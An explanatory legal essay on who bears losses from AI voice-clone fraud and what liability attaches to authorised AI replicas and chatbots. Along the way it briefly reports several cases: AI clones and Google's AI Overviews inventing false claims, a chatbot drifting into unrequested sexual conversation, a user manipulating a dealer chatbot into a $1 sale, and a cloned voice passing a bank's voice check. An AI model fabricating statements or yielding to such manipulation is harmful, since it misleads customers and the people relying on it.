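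Mrs Philipp relied on the Quincecare duty, named after a case in which a company's chairman misused money the company had borrowed from Barclays. Under that duty, a bank must make inquiries before it pays if it has reasonable grounds to think that a customer's agent is trying to defraud the customer. She wanted the courts to apply the same duty when a fraudster deceives the customer directly.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused in July 2023. Lord Leggatt explained that a bank must follow its customer's instructions if the account has enough money. DLA Piper's *Quincecare Duty Recast by the Supreme Court* (2023) quotes him as adding, "This duty is strict." The Quincecare duty is consistent with this because a dishonest agent has no authority to defraud the customer, which gives the bank reason to doubt that the order is really the customer's. Mrs Philipp gave the order herself, so the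 bank had no reason for such doubt. Lord Leggatt left regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse victims like her.

The law firm Travers Smith notes that the court did let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had failed to act promptly to recall the money once the fraud was discovered. That claim concerns what the bank did after the payments, so it doesn't conflict with the bank's duty to make them. In 2025 a High Court judge held that a receiving bank owes no similar duty to a victim who isn't its customer.

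If the invented company were English, it would have a slightly better argument than Mrs Philipp, because a clerk is an agent. If company rules required a second signature for payments above $100,000 and the bank knew it, the bank might have had reason to doubt the clerk's authority. But if the clerk was entitled to make both payments, the company is in the same position as Mrs Philipp.

### When the clone fools the bank

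Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice over the telephone. In 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, got through the automated voice check at Lloyds Bank with an AI copy of his own voice and heard his balance. If a thief did this with a copy of another customer's voice and then moved money, the payment would be unauthorised because an impostor gave the order, although the thief might have used the same clone to deceive the customer's grandmother.

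The US federal statute behind Regulation E excludes one-off transfers arranged by phone with bank staff. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), an appeals court applied that exclusion even though the customer said someone else had made the call. If a thief speaks to an employee instead of a machine, the consumer would therefore have to rely on Article 4A, which requires the bank to refund an unauthorised order unless it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure.

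For a business, the dispute would therefore be about the voice check. The company could argue that no careful bank should accept a voice as sufficient proof of identity when free software can clone one from a few seconds of speech. If the court still found the check reasonable, the company could shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief hadn't used its staff, its equipment or information from a source it controlled. If the thief copied the finance chief's voice from a conference talk on the organiser's website, the company probably didn't control the source, but if the company had posted the talk on its own website, the bank could argue that it did.

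### The Arup fraud

In the best-known theft by AI replica, the thieves deceived an employee, not a bank. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message described a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious until joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues.

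Everyone else on the call was fake. The police told reporters that the fraudsters had copied the people they impersonated from video and audio on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The police also said that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance and that the figures on screen gave orders but barely interacted with the employee. The case is a poor example of a live face swap, because the fraudsters succeeded without having to improvise a conversation.

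Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers, averaging $1.7 million each, to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The total was HK$200 million ($25.6 million). The fraud came to light when the employee contacted headquarters, and the police received a report on 29 January. They had made no arrests when they described the case to the press in early February.

Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. It told Dezeen that nobody had compromised its internal systems and that the fraud had not affected its financial stability, which suggests that it could afford the loss. News reports give no figure for money recovered and don't identify whether Arup, a bank or an insurer finally bore the loss.

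Arup had a weak legal claim against its bank because an employee had ordered every transfer and Hong Kong had no scheme requiring banks to refund such payments. Its best argument would have been that 15 large payments to five accounts in a week might have looked suspicious to the bank. But Arup had over 18,000 employees (Fortune, 2024), and a firm that size makes many large payments, so the sums would have stood out less than in a small company's account.

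### Compulsory refunds in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many fraudulent "authorised push payments", which are payments the customer sends directly. The rule replaced a voluntary code. It protects individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The sending and receiving accounts must both be in the UK. The rule covers Faster Payments, the network behind most online transfers, and the Bank of England has set similar terms for CHAPS, the network for large payments.

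The sending bank refunds the customer, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the receiving bank. Paying half gives the receiving bank a reason to watch for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money, a reason Article 4A largely fails to provide. Claims are capped at £85,000, although firms may choose to pay more. The sending bank can deduct up to £100. Victims generally have 13 months from the last payment to claim.

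A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or who showed gross negligence, such as by ignoring a specific warning from the bank. It can't use the negligence exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The scheme doesn't cover private disputes, such as one with a builder who did poor work.

In the first 18 months, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. That figure leaves out the nearly one-third of claims that didn't qualify, so it overstates a claimant's chance of being repaid. But it also counts money above the cap as unreimbursed, which makes firms' compliance look slightly worse than it was.

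The Payment Systems Regulator also commissioned a review from the consultancy Frontier Economics. According to the regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the reimbursement rate for all claims, qualifying or not, rose from 54% to 65%. Frontier estimated the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million after counting payment firms' extra costs. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) adds that there were about 35,000 fewer scams and that losses fell by £73 million a year.

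UK Finance, by contrast, recorded a 19% rise in losses for 2025, but the two figures measure different things. In its review, Frontier Economics assigned each scam to the date it happened and studied only the first year of the scheme, so it could draw no conclusions about scams that take a long time to surface. UK Finance's totals may also include payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover. UK Finance argues that the review undercounts romance and investment scams, whose victims can take months or years to realise they were defrauded. Fraud in which a cloned executive requests an urgent payment usually comes to light within days, so that objection matters less for the frauds closest to the invented case.

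There is little sign so far that refunds make people careless. The review found no significant moral hazard, and firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. The 3% figure is limited evidence, since firms can reject claims only for gross negligence and it therefore doesn't capture ordinary carelessness. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the regulator also surveyed more than 1,500 adults, and those who had received refunds said they had become more vigilant. People may overstate their caution in surveys, but nobody has yet produced figures showing that refunds make people less careful.

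### The European Union's new regulation

The EU is about to adopt a narrower refund rule in its Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member governments, approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is scheduled to hold a final vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so victims can't use it before the autumn of 2028.

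The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires a refund when a fraudster poses as a consumer's own bank, using channels that appear to belong to it, and manipulates the consumer into paying. A call in the cloned voice of a bank adviser, from what looks like the bank's number, would qualify. The consumer must notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount, with no cap, or justify a refusal, and it must prove any fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. This article does not cover businesses, or consumers who pay a fraudster imitating a grandchild or a celebrity.

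Another article may help some of those victims. It requires a bank to suspend a payment when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank doesn't, the payer bears none of the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. The article protects all payers, not only consumers, and the bank must prove that it complied. An unusual order doesn't by itself justify suspicion, so it wouldn't be enough to show that the invented company had never paid these accounts before. A company could have a stronger case with evidence that the bank's software had flagged the payments, as happened in *Patco*.

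Banks must also check that the name on a transfer matches the account, as banks in the euro area have done for euro transfers since October 2025. Even if a thief imitates a finance chief perfectly, this check can reveal that a payment meant for a known supplier is going to someone else's account. If a bank doesn't do the check properly and the payment goes wrong as a result, it must refund the payer.

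For unauthorised payments, the new regulation is in one respect more favourable to banks than current law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish customer who typed her login details into a fake bank website and lost about €700. On 15 October the court held that her bank had to refund her immediately even if she had been grossly negligent. The bank could try to recover the money from her afterwards, but would have to prove the negligence. Under the new text, a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence can withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, and can then refuse it.

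Platforms may have to share the cost of refunds. If a platform loses its protection under the Digital Services Act because it knew about fraudulent content and left it up, the bank should be able to recover what it refunded to customers deceived by that content. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* describes this as liability for platforms that ignore a report of fraud. However, the provision is in the recitals, which explain a law but don't normally create obligations, and a bank would have to claim under national law.

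A bank can reclaim from a platform only what it had to refund, and it seldom has to refund someone who sent money to a fake investment scheme. In most cases like the O'Leary advertisement, the platform would therefore owe the bank nothing. The regulation instead tries to prevent such losses by requiring very large platforms to check that anyone who advertises a regulated financial service is authorised to offer it.

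### Singapore and Australia

Singapore assigns losses according to who failed to take specified precautions. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank's duties include sending real-time alerts and imposing a 12-hour wait after a customer activates a new digital security token. If the bank breached any of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If it complied but a telecom company failed to block fraudulent text messages as required, the telecom company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss.

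The framework covers only phishing, in which a victim enters login details on a fake website or app and the thief uses them. It excludes payments that customers authorise themselves and cases in which they give their details away by telephone, so it would rarely apply to voice-clone fraud. Singapore deals with authorised payments mainly by trying to stop them. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of a person they believe is about to send money to a scammer. That power would suit cases like that of Mrs Philipp, who went ahead after a police officer warned her.

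Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, applies to more kinds of scam. Banks, telecom companies and digital platforms must prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams once the government designates their industry. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from any firm whose breach contributed to the loss. They may have to argue about what several companies should have done, using evidence that those companies hold, while a British victim only has to show that the payment qualifies.

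### Insurance and money handed over voluntarily

Many insurance policies make the same distinction as payment law, so they may not cover a theft like this one, though companies often assume they will. A typical "voluntary parting" exclusion rules out claims when the insured company, or anyone it trusted with its property, was tricked into handing it over. Insurers wrote such terms to separate theft from bad bargains, and the clerk's two payments fit the exclusion closely.

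Insurance against computer fraud may not help either. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a caller posing as a supplier asked the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details, and an email then confirmed the request. Apache lost about $2.4 million. A federal appeals court held that the policy didn't cover the loss because the email was only incidental to payments that Apache had chosen to make. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a different court held that the policy covered a $4.8 million loss because the thieves had manipulated the company's email system to make their messages appear to come from its president. Fraud using a cloned voice on an ordinary telephone line is closer to *Apache*, and is even harder to describe as computer fraud against the victim because it involves no email.

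Insurers sell separate "social engineering" cover for losses when employees are tricked into paying. The limit is often far lower than for other kinds of theft, and some policies require staff to confirm a request by calling a number already on file. With a limit of $250,000, the company in the invented example would still bear $90,000 of the loss, before any deductible. If its policy required that call and the clerk didn't make it, the insurer might pay nothing.

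### The rules applied to the $400,000

The company bears the loss under American law. Regulation E doesn't apply because the account belongs to a business, and under Article 4A the clerk's order counts as the company's own. The receiving banks aren't liable unless they actually knew that the account names didn't match or took part in the fraud. The company's most useful step is to call its bank at once, because the bank may be able to freeze or recall money that hasn't yet been moved elsewhere. That may be how the company got back $60,000.

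The British scheme would almost certainly exclude the company for having more than nine staff. The invented case doesn't give a headcount, but the company has a finance chief and an accounts department. If it did qualify, and both transfers had gone between UK accounts, they would count as a single claim because they belonged to one scam. Reimbursement would then be capped at £85,000, roughly $110,000, which is about a third of the missing $340,000.

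The result would change in both countries if the thief had used the clone to call the bank instead of the clerk. An American company could demand a refund unless the bank had followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. In Britain, the bank would normally have to refund an unauthorised payment in full by the end of the next business day, with no £85,000 cap. Larger businesses, however, can agree to weaker terms in their contracts.

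## The person copied should answer for an authorised replica

The finance chief in the invented case owes the company nothing, because the caller copied the voice without permission. But some people now commission replicas of themselves and invite others to deal with the replicas. If such a replica makes a false statement or a rash promise, the person it imitates is the obvious one to sue.

### Replicas that people run of themselves

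Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages. It began as a drafting aid. *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Allaire then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees because he can't meet them all himself. *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself* (Mattes, 2026) reports that the marketing chief of the Swedish company Klarna made a replica of himself so that staff could complain to it about budget cuts. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes job candidates sending a replica to the first interview. In 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie began charging fans $1 a minute to talk to a chatbot that spoke in her voice. It soon had sexually explicit conversations with some users, which Marjorie said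 nobody had programmed it to do.

A replica doesn't always act for the person copied or under their control. If Allaire's replica promised an employee a bonus, the employee's claim would be against Circle, because an executive who makes a deal for a named company doesn't normally become a party to it. A celebrity who licenses a likeness to a platform may have no control over what the replica says. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a company had given $8,000 in sponsorship to a website that published an allegedly defamatory email. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that the sponsor was not responsible for the website operator's actions because it had no right to control what the operator published. By the same reasoning, a celebrity who only licensed a face would not be responsible for everything the chatbot said, though they could still be liable for personally endorsing something they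 knew to be false. The argument for liability is therefore strongest against people who commission a replica for their own purposes and control its instructions. These people are both the person copied and the user, and can be called "owners".

Liu and colleagues asked people who they would blame if a replica of this kind misbehaved. They first showed 14 social media users sketches of eight possible clones, including one that chats with profile visitors and one that turns down invitations. Six of the 14 also volunteered to have clones of themselves chat with their friends. The friends knew they were talking to AI, and the six later read the conversations.

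All the owners said they would take responsibility if their clone behaved badly. "If I consented to this then it is kind of on me," one said. Most said they would contact the other person directly to put things right. The owners typically also partly blamed the developers, but not the clone.

The clones also made things up. When a friend asked one of them for the worst film its owner had ever watched, it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew that the owner had never seen it, but a stranger couldn't have known. People who didn't know the owner well were also more inclined to judge the owner by the clone. Almost everyone wanted to be told when they were talking to a clone, but some owners were less keen to reveal it.

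These were small-scale interviews about friendships, with no money at stake. Someone facing a claim for $50,000 might be slower to accept the blame. Still, the owners saw the clone as an extension of themselves, and an outsider probably would too.

### Why the owner should pay, and the main objection

The owner chooses to use the replica and benefits from it through saved time, new customers or fees from fans. The owner can also write its instructions, test it, read its conversations and switch it off, while an outsider dealing with the replica sees only its answers. *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* observes that computer scientists have paid too little attention to third parties who deal with an AI agent, although these people are central to the law of agency.

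Without liability, an owner could also keep the deals that turned out well and disown the rest. DeMott's *Ratification* describes a similar danger when an employee makes an unauthorised deal. The employer can wait to see how the market moves before deciding whether to approve it, while the other side may have given up other opportunities.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee everything a generative model will say. Marjorie's chatbot is an example. *Digital Doppelgangers* (Methuku and Myakala, 2025) warns that a clone's behaviour may drift away from what the person intended. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions and act at great speed and scale. A self-employed tutor cannot read a replica's thousands of conversations a day, and one bad answer could cost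 the tutor more than the replica ever earned.

But an owner can predict that the replica will sometimes make things up, even if they can't predict what it will make up. The owner can keep the replica off dangerous subjects or require a person to confirm any promise about money, while the outsider can do neither. The objection is therefore a better reason to limit what a careful owner owes than to excuse owners altogether.

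### Why software is not an agent in law

The word "agent" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. Desai (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean software that perceives the world, reasons and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. In law, agency is a relationship between two persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines it as arising when a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Like the Restatement of Torts, the Restatement of Agency isn't binding, but courts often follow it.

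A replica can't consent or owe duties, so it can't be a legal agent. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, says the law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. A court could still apply four doctrines of agency law to replicas by analogy.

| Doctrine | What it requires | Example with a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done | The owner's instructions allow a 20% discount |
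| Apparent authority | An outsider reasonably believes that the actor has authority, because of something the principal said or did | The owner's website invites customers to agree terms with the replica |
| Estoppel | Someone carelessly causes a false belief, or knows of it and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, and an outsider justifiably relies on it to their cost | The owner leaves a hijacked replica online |
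| Ratification | The principal approves an unauthorised act afterwards, knowing the material facts | The owner reads the record of an unauthorised sale and keeps the money |

Treating the replica as a tool makes the owner's position worse in one respect. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on private business, which lawyers call a "frolic". DeMott says a malfunctioning program is not comparable, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. But the tool analysis can also help the owner, because someone harmed by a tool usually has to show that its owner was careless, whereas employers must pay for their employees' negligence at work even if they were careful themselves.

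For contracts, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act supports the tool analysis. Every state except New York has adopted this model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody on the owner's side knew about it. The drafters' commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

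The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* expressly adds that an act of the person's electronic agent counts as the person's own. A spoken promise is an electronic record only if it is stored, so the attribution rule may not apply to an unrecorded telephone call. The Act also excludes bank transfers under Article 4A.

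The Act's drafters assumed in 1999 that a program could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that later programs might learn and write their own instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. An owner could therefore argue that a generative model falls outside the definition. That argument might backfire, because even if the replica is not an electronic agent, the owner still chose to put it in front of customers.

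### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

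In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for misleading information from its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The duty came from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against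 another.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or what the airline had done to keep it accurate, so Rivers never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. A later defendant with good records could still argue that it took reasonable care even though its chatbot gave a wrong answer.

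### Three versions of one example

Suppose a financial adviser who works alone puts a talking replica of herself on her website, and the site keeps a record of every conversation. She charges $2,000 a year and has told the replica it may offer new clients up to 20% off.

In the first version, the replica offers a client 20% off and the client accepts. The adviser is bound because the offer followed her instructions and the Act lets a program make a contract for her. If she later bills the client for the full $2,000, he owes only $1,600. Nobody has committed a wrong, so nobody owes damages unless she refuses to perform.

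She would probably be bound even if her secret limit had been 10%. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that compared live voices with recordings. The agent was allowed to promise only pay that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised pay unconditionally, as was normal in the music business. The company had to honour the promise because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit. Likewise, 20% off is an ordinary discount. The result would differ for a customer who manipulated the replica. In 2023 a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He could hardly have claimed a reasonable belief that the dealer meant it.

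In the second version, the replica makes up a guarantee, telling a client that a certain fund is certain to return 8% in a year. He invests $50,000, and a year later his holding is worth $35,000. His claim depends on what the guarantee meant. If it was the adviser's own promise, he can ask for the $54,000 she promised less the $35,000 he still has, which is $19,000. If it was a false statement about the fund, damages usually aim to put him where he would have been without it. Assuming he would have kept his money in cash, his loss is $15,000.

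The first claim is difficult because advisers don't normally promise to cover their clients' losses, so the client would struggle to show that he reasonably thought this one had. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address at a company's domain to order old railway cars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The court held that the address alone did not justify the seller's belief that he could bind the company. The client has a better case than the seller did, because the adviser provided the replica to discuss investments, but a personal guarantee is still surprising. Contract law may also release her from the promise if the client had reason to know that it was a mistake.

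The second claim is more promising, because funds with guaranteed returns do exist and the client could reasonably believe that this was one. He would have to prove that the adviser was careless, for example by showing that she had never tested the replica with questions about risk or had ignored an earlier complaint. A prominent warning beside the chat window would help her defence, but it would be weaker if she had not told him that he was talking to a replica, since he would then have thought that she had vouched for the fund herself. A fraud claim would probably fail, because she did not know about the statement. If she had to pay, she might try to recover the money from the replica's maker, depending on their contract.

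She could also become bound later by ratifying the promise. She would do so if she read the conversation, understood that the replica had given her personal guarantee, and told the client that she stood by it. Merely keeping her annual fee would be weaker evidence of ratification, particularly if she had not read the conversation. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a lawyer settled a client's injury claim without permission and stole the $25,000. The client got the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. DeMott explains that the court refused to treat this as clear approval of the settlement because nothing in the client's paperwork showed that taking the money would have that effect.

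In the third version, an intruder steals the adviser's password and makes the replica tell the client to pay the adviser's $1,600 fee into a new account. The client pays, and the intruder disappears. The intruder committed fraud and owes the client the money, but the practical dispute is whether the client must pay the adviser again.

The instruction was not the adviser's act, so the Act doesn't attribute it to her. She may have trouble proving that an intruder gave it, though she may not have to. A Maryland statute on software and digital information contracts, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a message came from a particular person. The client could start with the fact that the instruction came through the adviser's website. Her login records would then be important evidence.

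Even if she proves the intrusion, estoppel may stop her from relying on it. If she used the same password everywhere, or noticed a strange login on Monday and left the replica running until he paid on Wednesday, a court could treat his fee as paid. American courts have handled hacked email similarly. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to tell a buyer to send about $736,000 for 20 vehicles to the wrong bank account. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling and sent the case back to determine whose carelessness had contributed to the loss, and by how much.

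### Impostors and forged cheques

People copied without their consent have not invited anyone to rely on the replica. American cheque law has long dealt with similar impersonations, and it favours the person impersonated.

Suppose a swindler poses as a well-known supplier, persuades a company to write that supplier a cheque, then signs the supplier's name on the back and cashes it. Under the impostor rule in Article 3 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the loss normally falls on the company, because the swindler fooled it. If the bank was careless, the company can recover part of the money from it. The real supplier owes nothing. The same reasoning would leave the loss from the invented call with the defrauded company, not the finance chief.

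Under a separate rule, someone whose carelessness contributes substantially to a forged signature can't rely on the forgery against a bank that paid the cheque in good faith. The standard example is an employer who keeps a rubber signature stamp and blank cheques in an unlocked drawer. If the bank was also careless, the two share the loss. The rule only prevents the careless person from denying the signature, and does not make them liable to everyone the forger cheats.

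An authorised replica is like the signature stamp, because its owner made it to produce statements that others would accept as the owner's. Protecting it with a weak password is like keeping the stamp in an unlocked drawer. The finance chief's conference talk is more like a signed letter. A forger can copy the signature, but nobody thinks it careless to sign letters. English law requires even less of the person copied. A bank's customers must write their cheques with care and report forgeries they know about, but in *Tai Hing Cotton Mill v. Liu Chong Hing Bank* (1985) the Privy Council refused to add a general duty to guard against forgery.

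### Silence after learning of the fraud

The duty to report known forgeries shows how silence can create liability. In *Greenwood v. Martins Bank* (1933), a husband discovered that his wife had been forging his signature on cheques and agreed not to tell the bank. About eight months later he said he would report her, and she killed herself. He then sued the bank for the money. The House of Lords held that he could no longer rely on the forgeries, because his silence had deprived the bank of its chance to sue over them while she was alive. Although he had not helped with the forgery, he was the bank's customer and knew it was being deceived.

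The Restatement's estoppel rule could make someone liable even without such a relationship. A person who never suggested that an impostor had authority can be liable if they know that others believe it and may act on it, but do not take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. The rule applies only to transactions supposedly made on that person's account. It would fit well if a clone of the finance chief asked a friend for a personal loan and the chief knew that the friend was about to pay.

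It fits the call to the clerk less well, because the payments were supposedly for the company. But the finance chief has a separate duty as an employee. If the chief learned that someone was phoning the accounts department with a cloned voice but said nothing before the clerk paid, the company could sue the chief for failing to warn it.

Silence can sometimes count as ratification too. Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* traces how American courts came to bind people to unauthorised contracts made in their names when they said nothing afterwards. But a person can normally ratify only what someone did while acting, or claiming to act, on their behalf. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about unwanted text messages that was decided on this limit. The limit would normally rule out ratification when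 a fraudster uses a voice clone to pose as a finance chief, because the fraudster claims to be that person rather than to act for them. There are exceptions, since Article 3 of the Uniform Commercial Code allows people to ratify forged signatures. Even so, a victim who has gained nothing from the fraud and is still finding out what happened has not approved it by staying quiet.

The estoppel rule doesn't fit a celebrity such as Kevin O'Leary. He may know that fraudsters use his face in advertisements, but he can't know which viewers believe them, and the people who buy the shares aren't dealing with him or anyone who claims to be acting for him. If a court did find a duty to warn, one clear public statement would probably satisfy it, since he can't contact the people who saw the advertisement. Meta might be able to contact them, because it showed them the advertisement.

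## Whose act it is when the model chooses the words

In the invented case, the thief made up the story about two urgent payments. Suppose the thief had instead told a voice agent running on its maker's servers to pose as the finance chief, and the agent told the clerk that a supplier was about to sue. The thief never thought of that story, and nobody at the maker knew about it.

One view is that the story is the thief's act, because the thief asked for the deception. Another is that it is the maker's act, because the maker's system composed it. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) wants American courts to hold the companies responsible. A third view is that the story is nobody's act, because nobody intended it. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at a hearing in June 2026, "Does an AI agent ever have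 intent?"

These views conflict less than they seem to. Who made a statement and what that person knew are separate legal questions, and more than one person can be responsible for making the same statement. Judges have usually found someone to treat as the speaker or actor, but they have had more trouble deciding what that person knew.

### Who "creates or develops" the words under Section 230

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. The statute counts as a provider any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that a user and a company can both be providers, so a company doesn't get the protection merely by showing that a user asked for the material.

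In the simplest case, a thief types every word of a script and chooses a clone of the finance chief's voice to read it. The clerk believes the words because of the voice, which the maker's model generated. The maker could cite *Suddeth v. Meta*, which Meta won because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements in their advertisements. The defrauded company would answer that Meta had only distributed the advertisements, whereas the maker produced the false voice. The maker's defence therefore looks strong for the words but weaker for the voice.

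If a scammer asks an advertising tool for a video in which Kevin O'Leary promises large weekly returns, the model might add that he doubled his own money in March and guarantees the fund personally. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which treated the wording that Meta's tool added to scam advertisements as Meta's own. The scammers in that case had supplied the gist of the lie, so a company's position is worse if its model adds a falsehood that nobody requested. Goldman says one way to read *Bouck* is that Section 230 barely applies to anything new that a generative model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word.

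Finally, suppose a retired teacher asks a general-purpose chatbot about her pension. The chatbot recommends a fund and claims to be a particular financial adviser, a real person who works in her town. She supplied neither the name nor the advice, so the company has to attribute them to some other outside source. It can't easily name the chatbot as that source. Reason describes the chatbot as the "information content provider", but the statute reserves that term for a person or entity, and a chatbot is neither. Responsibility would have to fall on the company that runs the chatbot.

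The company might instead point to the people who wrote its training data, arguing that the model only rearranges what they said. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and they can still commit libel. A ruling about LiveRamp, a data company that sold files on consumers, also weighs against this argument. The court held that LiveRamp was responsible, at least in part, for creating the files, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The chatbot company's argument would be stronger if its chatbot had repeated a lie already published on a website.

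Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune in 2025 that courts would keep extending Section 230's protection to AI companies as far as possible. He noted that some courts had already excused companies for the output of algorithms that the courts considered "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to deny AI companies this protection, but another senator blocked it.

American courts have mostly ruled on neighbouring questions. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes *Ryan v. X*, a 2024 decision in which a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. The same year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child. According to the firm's August 2026 survey, courts have yet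 to decide whether the statute protects generative features that evaluate, transform or summarise other people's content. The pension chatbot is even further from settled law, since it has no particular piece of content to summarise.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has answered a similar question under different law. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a publishing house's name together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary shown with search results, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also falsely linked the publisher to companies involved in subscription traps. The first source it cited didn't mention the publisher.

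The publisher and a related company sued. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google directly liable because the overviews were Google's own content. Google therefore couldn't use the protections that European law gives hosts or that German courts give search engines. The court banned Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

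PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's three reasons. First, the overviews used their own words and structure, unlike a list of links. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, which the court considered the most important point. Third, if Google only had to remove obvious violations, many victims would have no effective remedy, because the source websites hadn't made the false statements and so weren't liable for them. Google maintains that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

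Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that casual readers may accept a self-contained statement without checking it. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to verify every overview.

In the court's view, the absence of a human author also weakened Google's defence. German law gives opinions strong protection, and the claim about dubious practices counted as an opinion. But an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction, so the court gave less weight to Google's interest in free expression.

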